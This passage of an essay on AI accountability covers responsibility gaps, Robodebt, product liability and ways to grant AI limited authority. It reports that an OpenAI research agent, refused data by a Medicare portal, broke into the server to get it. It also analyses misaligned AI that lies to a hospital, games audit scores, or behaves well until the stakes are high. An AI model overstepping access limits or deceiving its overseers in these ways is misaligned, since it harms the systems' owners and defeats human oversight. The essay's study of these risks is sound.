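With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets the first condition. If a lift falls because the maker used weak cable, we blame the maker, and if it falls because the owner overloaded it, we blame the owner. Matthias thinks blame becomes progressively harder to assign when machines learn. A programmer can read the rules in a traditional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, without readable rules. A system that keeps learning by trial and error while in use will also make errors as part of its normal operation. Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

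Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong target, and they didn't control what it chose. Its commander accepted a risk but didn't order this attack, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold him responsible for a choice his orders didn't determine. The aircraft can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes choices that nobody else fully controls but is too young to bear responsibility. Since he thinks fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

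The ministry's bill could produce the same pattern. The developer would have disclosed a 3 per cent error rate, Parliament would have voted for a system with a better record than the officials had, and the official who carried out the clinic's closure would have had no power to refuse.

But the argument depends on how precisely someone has to foresee the harm. Parliament can't foresee that this patient's clinic will close by mistake, though it can easily foresee about 30 bad decisions in 1,000. A factory owner who empties poison into a river is to blame for the illness downstream even if he can't say who will fall ill. A defender of Matthias could reply that the factory owner took an unreasonable risk, whereas parliament may have taken a reasonable one. That seems right, but it narrows the responsibility gap to harms that nobody could reasonably have expected and harms that were worth risking,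 and human surgeons often cause the second kind too.

People may want to blame someone even when nobody deserves it. John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots could open a "retribution gap", because people who suffer harm look for a culprit to punish, and if machines cause more of the harm, they will less often find one who deserves it. He worried that they would then punish people who didn't deserve it or lose faith in the law. Lima and colleagues' survey of 3,315 people gives his argument some support. Respondents wanted to punish AI systems but doubted that punishment would deter the systems or achieve retribution.

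Danaher has since argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If two patients have equally good claims to the last hospital bed, a doctor who has to choose between them may feel guilty whichever one she picks, and leaving the choice to a machine would spare her that. This is a humane argument, but guilt is also useful. A minister who expects to feel terrible about closing either of two wards has a strong motive to find the money to keep both open.

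### Several gaps, or no gap at all

In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that talk of a single responsibility gap confuses four problems. There may be nobody to blame for a harm. The people involved may be unable to explain their conduct to those they affected. Officials may be unable to account for a decision to the public. And people may not know in advance what they are responsible for preventing.

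The distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem may not help with another. If the ministry published the system's reasons for every decision, parliament could examine why the clinic had closed, but there might still be nobody to blame. If a court fined the developer, the patient might still have no explanation.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because holding someone responsible involves many different practices. People can demand reasons, correct bad behaviour or restrict what a wrongdoer may do, and they can do some of this to a machine as well as to those who use it. The ministry could take decisions about hospital closures away from a system that made them badly. That would protect future patients, but it wouldn't give the woman with cancer what she could get from a person who understood what he had done to her.

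Maximilian Kiener takes the opposite view to Matthias in his article *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance*. He thinks many people are typically responsible for a harm that an AI system causes, and the difficulty is how to deal with them all. In the ministry's case, the developer might have skipped a test, the ministry might have bought the system without an audit, and members of parliament might, without reading the evidence, have removed the officials' power to refuse. Each could blame somebody else, even though any of them could have prevented the closure.

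For the patient, too many culprits can feel much like none.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, did not use machine learning. The agency responsible, now called Services Australia, took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

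Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would therefore make it look as if she had earned that much while reporting nothing, and the agency would demand money back. She would then have to prove the debt wrong, perhaps with payslips from several years before.

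Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had raised at least $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from them. Two mothers told a later inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, traced who had made the decisions. In her July 2023 report, Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials devised it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was not lawful without new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, took the proposal to cabinet without that warning. Holmes found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

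The case fits Kiener's account much better than Matthias's. So many people had a part in it that each could think the decision belonged to somebody else. There was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the program did what its designers had specified, anyone could have checked the arithmetic by hand, and the lawyers had foreseen the legal problem.

Those people answered for it slowly and unevenly. The government conceded in court in late 2019 that one of the debts was unlawful, and began refunding people in 2020. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but the former officials could no longer be dismissed. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another 475 million dollars in compensation.

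Robodebt therefore shows that accountability can fail even when humans hold authority. Even so, Holmes could question ministers and officials in public, compare their evidence with old emails and name those she considered at fault. If the same unlawful rule had been hidden in a language model's parameters, with no lawyer's warning on file, her commission would have had much less evidence to examine.

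### The Medicare portal

Services Australia also runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June 2026, a more capable system, an internal OpenAI agent, targeted one of the agency's websites. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal.

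The portal refused the agent some of the information it was looking for. The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence". He also called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI said that the information consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

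The break-in did much less harm than Robodebt, but blame for it is harder to assign. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". That defence resembles Matthias's argument, but it is incomplete because people at the company chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards and with access to the live internet. They may not have foreseen an attack on an Australian health website, but they could have foreseen that an agent trained to finish its tasks might not stop when a website denied it access. How obvious this was in June is debatable, since OpenAI's agents didn't attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, until July.

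The delay that followed is easier to judge. The break-in took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but the company didn't notify Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. OpenAI said it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public.

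OpenAI's staff had direct control over that email, with no learning system involved. They knew about the break-in and could have told the government at any time, so they met both of Matthias's conditions for blame. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before the formal notice. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that Altman later acknowledged problems with the company's protocols.

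The government had failures of its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal was an old system and that the Australian investigation was also meant to find out why nobody had detected the intrusion. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

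Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said he had told Altman of his disappointment. On Cogley's account, "disappointment" may have been the right word, because it isn't clear that OpenAI and Australia had a relationship in which one owed the other goodwill. The agent couldn't have betrayed the government either, because the government had never trusted it with anything. But a government that gave an OpenAI system authority over its hospitals would have that kind of relationship with the company, and a month's silence about a serious fault would then look much more like betrayal.

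Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October that the break-in should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). He said OpenAI now watched its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet, and that this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

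Companies could still choose whether to disclose such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to disclose them.

### Blaming a company for what it failed to prevent

OpenAI has not faced prosecution. Marles said in September that the case raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, but the Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. When reporters asked Albanese that month whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law. Hacking offences usually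 require a person who intends to get in and knows he has no permission, and in this case only a machine looked for a way in.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that engages in harmful conduct and don't take reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would look at what the company had done beforehand, and wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended a particular break-in or that the machine intended anything. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", as Information Age reports.

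Burke's remark is a direct answer to the condition of foresight. A person who leaves a loaded gun on a playground can't excuse himself by saying he didn't predict which child would pick it up. The offence could close much of the responsibility gap if a court can tell what the reasonable steps were. That will be hard for behaviour nobody has seen before, which is where the gap is most likely.

The government also plans an AI safety regulator, which would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). The regulator could penalise companies that don't notify the government of incidents quickly. Infobae describes immediate reporting as compulsory under the new policy, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh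 Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The government intends to put its legislation to parliament in 2027. It has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

Companies that report break-ins promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. This protection makes sense because hiding a break-in could otherwise cost less than reporting it. Suppose the fine is 10 million dollars and outsiders would discover only one in five hidden break-ins. Hiding one would then cost the company 2 million on average, while reporting it would cost the full 10 million. To make reporting cheaper, the law would have to cut the fine for companies that report to less than 2 million, or add more than 40 million for those caught hiding. The chance of discovery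 may be lower than one in five, since Services Australia hadn't noticed the break-in by itself.

### Compensation without blame

The law can also make a company pay for harm without deciding whether it deserves blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defective product even if it was careful. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly extends this rule to software, including AI systems, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software.

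A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. But a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The court can also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Courts have to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective, and a developer can be liable for faults it introduces in later updates.

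This would only partly help the woman with cancer. The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so she could claim for the effects of the delay. But she would have to show that the decision about her clinic resulted from a defect, meaning that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer would reply that a system with 30 errors in 1,000 is safer than the officials were, and that one bad decision doesn't make it defective.

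Financial loss alone isn't enough for a claim either. If Robodebt had been a defective product under this law, someone who became clinically depressed because of it might have had a case, but someone who only paid a debt she didn't owe would not. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. Liability can therefore still depend on whether the defect was foreseeable, even though the law was meant to apply without blame.

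The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier for victims to sue over faults by the people who build or use AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Someone who can answer

People expect something from those who govern them that even full compensation would not provide. Hertzberg treats the trust of an electorate as a special case, because a new president doesn't know most of her voters, but she is still aware of their claims on her, and they trust her as an individual. If he is right that only a human being can betray trust, the ministry's system can't hold a public trust in this sense, however well it spends the money. A patient could rely on the system and be legally required to obey it, but she couldn't accuse it of letting her down and expect the accusation to matter to it.

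A human officeholder might hold the trust on the system's behalf. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed something like this for autonomous weapons in 2015, with a military commander agreeing in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons under her command did. Kiener rejects this version because agreeing to be blamed doesn't make a person guilty, just as a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's theft doesn't become a thief.

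He defends a more modest idea, that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes simply by declaring that they are, even after the harm has happened. The health minister could visit the woman with cancer, explain why her clinic closed, apologise and say what would change. The minister would owe the patient all of this, despite having done nothing wrong personally. Good ministers already do much the same for the mistakes of civil servants they have never met.

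Having the minister answer for the system would achieve little if she couldn't find out why it had closed the clinic or do anything about it. Under the bill as it stands, she couldn't refuse the system's decisions, so she would be apologizing for something she had no power to stop and might have to let happen again. She would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she didn't control. To answer for it usefully, she would need at least access to its records, prompt notice of its faults from the developer and the power to suspend it.

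Robodebt's ministers had all the power they needed, yet hundreds of thousands of people waited years for an admission that the debts were unlawful. Having a person in charge therefore doesn't guarantee an honest answer. But the woman with cancer could put her question to the minister in public and, if the answer was bad, campaign for the minister's removal.

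## Granting limited authority without full trust

Voters can remove a minister they never trusted. Many liberal writers have considered this lack of trust normal and designed public offices on the assumption that any officeholder might be a scoundrel. If they were right, the ministry could give its AI system some power without first proving that the system has goodwill, as long as the ministry limited the damage the system could do if it had none.

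### Designing offices for knaves

David Hume stated the principle in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He wrote that people who design a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave who acts only from private interest. Hume didn't believe this of most people, but he thought it was the right assumption in politics because people behave worse in groups, where a man who cheats for his party can count on its members to approve.

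James Madison applied a similar idea to the American constitution in the 51st *Federalist* paper (1788). He considered elections the main control on a government, but said experience had shown the need for further precautions. He recommended dividing power among several offices and giving each officeholder the means and a personal motive to resist the others. A president who defends his powers against Congress may protect citizens even if he cares only about his own importance.

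Citizens can have confidence in a state's rules and checks without trusting the people in office. Hardin thinks most citizens can't trust those officials anyway.

Designing an office for a machine is harder than designing one for a person. Everyone knows that Hume's knave is greedy, so lawmakers can use his greed to make him serve the public, but the ministry doesn't know what its system would do for gain, or what would count as gain. Madison's design also needs rivals with separate interests. Suppose an auditing system misses one betrayal in ten. Two such systems that fail independently would both miss only one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model would probably miss the same ones.

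Other limits work regardless of the holder's intentions. A bank card with a £500 limit stops an honest spender and a thief at the same point. Parliament could cap the system's spending in the same way, as long as the system couldn't change the cap. The Medicare portal refused to give OpenAI's agent some information, but the agent found another way in.

Madison didn't think institutional design was enough. In Federalist No. 55, he wrote that people have some qualities that call for distrust and others that justify esteem and confidence, and that republican government depends on the good qualities more than any other form does. His view fits the liberal tradition's claim that political authority shouldn't rest on the goodwill of rulers alone, but not the stronger claim that it has never rested on their goodwill.

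### Who checks the checkers?

Checks can also damage the work they are meant to protect. Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that new systems of accountability in British public life often distorted the proper aims of professional work. Officials tended to choose performance indicators that were easy to measure, which gave professionals a reason to work towards the indicators. A hospital might, for instance, shorten its waiting list by treating the easiest cases first.

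An AI system may not resent inspection as a conscientious nurse might, but targets could distort its behavior more than a nurse's. A nurse who has to see every patient within four hours knows what the rule is for, and will probably break it when somebody is dying. If a developer trains a system on its auditors' scores, the system may learn only what raises the scores.

O'Neill also argued that a chain of guarantees, however long, is useless unless it ends with a source that people trust. The ministry can hire one auditor to check the system and another to check the first, but eventually it has to take somebody's word. Confidence in rules therefore reduces the number of people patients have to trust, but not to zero.

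### Capping the harm

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how much information to give an AI system that may be either aligned or misaligned. Its example is cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat, which doctors now recommend based on a patient's age and a few other facts. An AI system might find other traits that predict who will benefit. But a misaligned one might lie about them, and checking its claims against existing records would catch only some of the lies.

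Suppose a hospital knows that a risky treatment would help 40 per cent of patients and fail for the other 60 per cent. Treating a patient scores 1 if it helps and −1 if it fails, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Without further information the hospital would treat nobody, because treating everybody would score −20 per 100 patients. It then lets an AI use a trait that 40 per cent of patients have, and asks the AI how the trait relates to whether the treatment would help. The hospital will treat any group in which, according to the AI, the treatment would help at least half the patients.

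In the best case, the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI reports this truthfully. The hospital treats those 40 of every 100 patients and scores 40. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody with the trait needs it and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report matches the hospital's records. The hospital then treats all 60 patients without the trait, none of whom needs treatment, and scores −60.

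The hospital can reduce the possible loss by limiting what the AI can lie about. Suppose that only 25 per cent of patients need a treatment, and the hospital lets the AI use a single trait that separates 1 per cent of patients from the other 99 per cent. To get the larger group treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of it needs treatment. That is more than 49 of every 100 patients, and the hospital knows from its records that only 25 do. The AI can therefore mislead the hospital into treating at most 1 per cent of patients, but the same limit applies to how many an honest AI can help.

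This cap depends on what the hospital already knows. If half of all patients need the treatment, the AI can claim that 50 of the 99 do, which agrees with the records and gets the whole larger group treated.

As the hospital separates off a larger group, the possible gain and the possible loss in the 25 per cent case also grow at the same rate. A hospital that cared only about its average score would therefore let the AI influence as many patients as was useful if the hospital thought the best case more likely than the worst, and no patients otherwise. Separating off 1 per cent makes sense for a hospital that must limit its possible loss to a certain size.

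By analogy, parliament could give the ministry's system a narrow jurisdiction, such as binding authority over 1 per cent of the hospital budget, or 2 million if ten hospitals have 20 million each. The analogy is limited because Fudenberg and Liang's AI makes recommendations, and in their model each wrongly treated patient adds the same amount of harm. A bad decision about flu vaccine can waste the 2 million, but a bad decision about the software that sends out ambulances could paralyse every hospital in the country. Parliament would therefore have to choose the jurisdiction by what could go wrong in it, rather than by its cost.

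The ministry needs much less trust in its system if it chooses the system's jurisdiction well. It was only 80 per cent sure that the system was aligned, well short of what the bill required. But 80 per cent is enough to justify granting authority if the possible harm is less than four times the possible good. Authority over vaccine orders might meet that condition if an official could cancel an order within a week, but authority to close maternity wards probably wouldn't.

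### Raising the stakes slowly

A ministry that started with vaccine orders would soon have to decide when to add something more important. Economists call raising the stakes gradually "starting small". In the model by Atakan and colleagues, the party with the hidden bias makes the decisions, so the model resembles granting authority more than taking advice. They show that the greater the potential conflict of interest, the smaller the first decisions should be and the faster the later ones should grow. If the conflict could be large, the stakes stay very small for a long time and then rise quickly towards the end.

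Whether this exposes an enemy depends partly on how fast the stakes rise. In the two-decision version of Sobel's game, an enemy waited if the next decision was worth more than twice the present one. Suppose the ministry triples the stakes at each stage, from 1 to 3, 9, 27 and 81. An enemy would behave well four times, forgoing a total of 40, and then take the 81. If the ministry instead raised the stakes by 50% each time, the enemy would do best to betray it at the first stage, when the ministry would lose only 1. The ministry would need 11 increases instead of four to reach at least 81.

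Raising the stakes slowly works here because the enemy loses something by making good decisions. But a system that aimed to control the whole budget might lose nothing by ordering vaccine correctly, and if it were patient enough, it would pass every stage however slowly the stakes rose. If it instead valued a gain 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, raising the stakes by 10 per cent a year would make waiting unattractive. The ministry would then need about 46 years to raise them from 1 to 81.

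Starting small is still worthwhile because many faults appear even when a system has little authority. A system that had learned to neglect people who never go to hospital might do so in its first vaccination campaign, when officials could easily correct it. The ministry can also keep the power to withdraw the system's authority at every level, although withdrawing it becomes harder once the officials who used to do the work have left.

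### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a minister that would oversee all public procurement, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Diella had worked since January as an assistant on the government's online services website. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes an official page that credits it with 972,000 interactions by September. Those interactions were evidence that Diella could help people use online services, but they provided very little evidence about whether it could judge a tender.

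The law gave Diella much less authority than the title "minister" suggested. Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reported that Diella's avatar told parliament it was there to help people, not to replace them. Two weeks after the announcement, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* judged Diella "not really part of the government".

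Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court, which rejected their request in October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The Court found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet. It described Diella as a platform for processing procurement data, without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). It added that technology cannot create, widen, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give officials and public bodies, and that whoever holds a power remains responsible for its use.

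Diella therefore received no legal power to award contracts. That decision still belongs to the official or public body with the legal authority to make it, which is also accountable for it.

The Court's remarks on AI would count strongly against the ministry's bill if Albania were considering it, but they don't settle the question. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the Court dismissed the case without ruling on its merits. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had considered questions it wasn't asked.

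The government has since described a more modest role for AI. An undated announcement, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, set the autumn of the following year as the target for introducing AI into procurement. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that in November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised procurement system, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, despite early claims about the plan, the process will not be confined to Diella's screen and anyone with concerns will be able to check it manually.

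Manual checks can give a losing bidder some protection even if he knows nothing about Diella's aims, as long as the people who run the system and hear complaints are honest.

Albanian prosecutors accuse senior officials at the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed the country's AI minister, Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Koha reported that the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest but had not yet been formally charged. The accusations remain unproven. If they are true, the people who ultimately vouched for Diella were engaged in the corruption it was supposed to prevent.

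A system can also gain influence that no law gives it. The official who signs an Albanian contract may refuse Diella's analysis, so Diella only gives advice under the test of who may refuse. But if its file on a building firm leaves out a safety certificate, the official may reject the firm's bid without realising she had a decision to make. She will also have to explain herself if she overrules a warning about a risky bidder who then fails, but will probably face fewer questions if she follows the warning. After a few years, the system could be making most of the decisions she signs.

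### What the limits leave open

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, the company says it expects to widen the range of things AI systems may do on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour improves. It treats giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible.

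The distinction between power that people can take back and power that they can't is the right one for the ministry's bill. But a patient could reasonably ask whose trust has to grow before a system gets more power. A developer earns more as its systems do more, so its growing trust in them is weaker evidence than an independent auditor's would be. The staged approach is also vulnerable to hostile systems, which may behave well at one stage in order to reach the next.

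Even well-designed limits can't do everything that goodwill would. Suppose parliament lets a health ministry's AI system place vaccine orders costing up to 2 million, with random audits and the minister able to suspend it. On a Friday night, flu breaks out in a rural town, and a supplier offers enough doses for 2.3 million. The system could split the order in two to get round the cap, but parliament could have foreseen and banned that. The system could also wait until Monday, which breaks no rule. A well-meaning system would phone the minister at home, though no rule requires it to.

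An official who cared about the town, or took the purpose of her office seriously, would telephone. Parliament could add a rule about weekend outbreaks, but the next emergency might be a contaminated batch or a collapsed bridge on the way to the clinic. Limits can stop a system from doing much harm, but they can't ensure it does what nobody thought to require.

Parliament could reduce this remaining discretion by making the system ask about anything unusual. That would be practical for vaccine orders, because most are routine and officials can soon see whether there were too many doses or too few. But almost every decision about a maternity ward involves something unusual, such as a road that floods in winter or a midwife about to retire, so the system would have to ask nearly every time and would become an adviser again.
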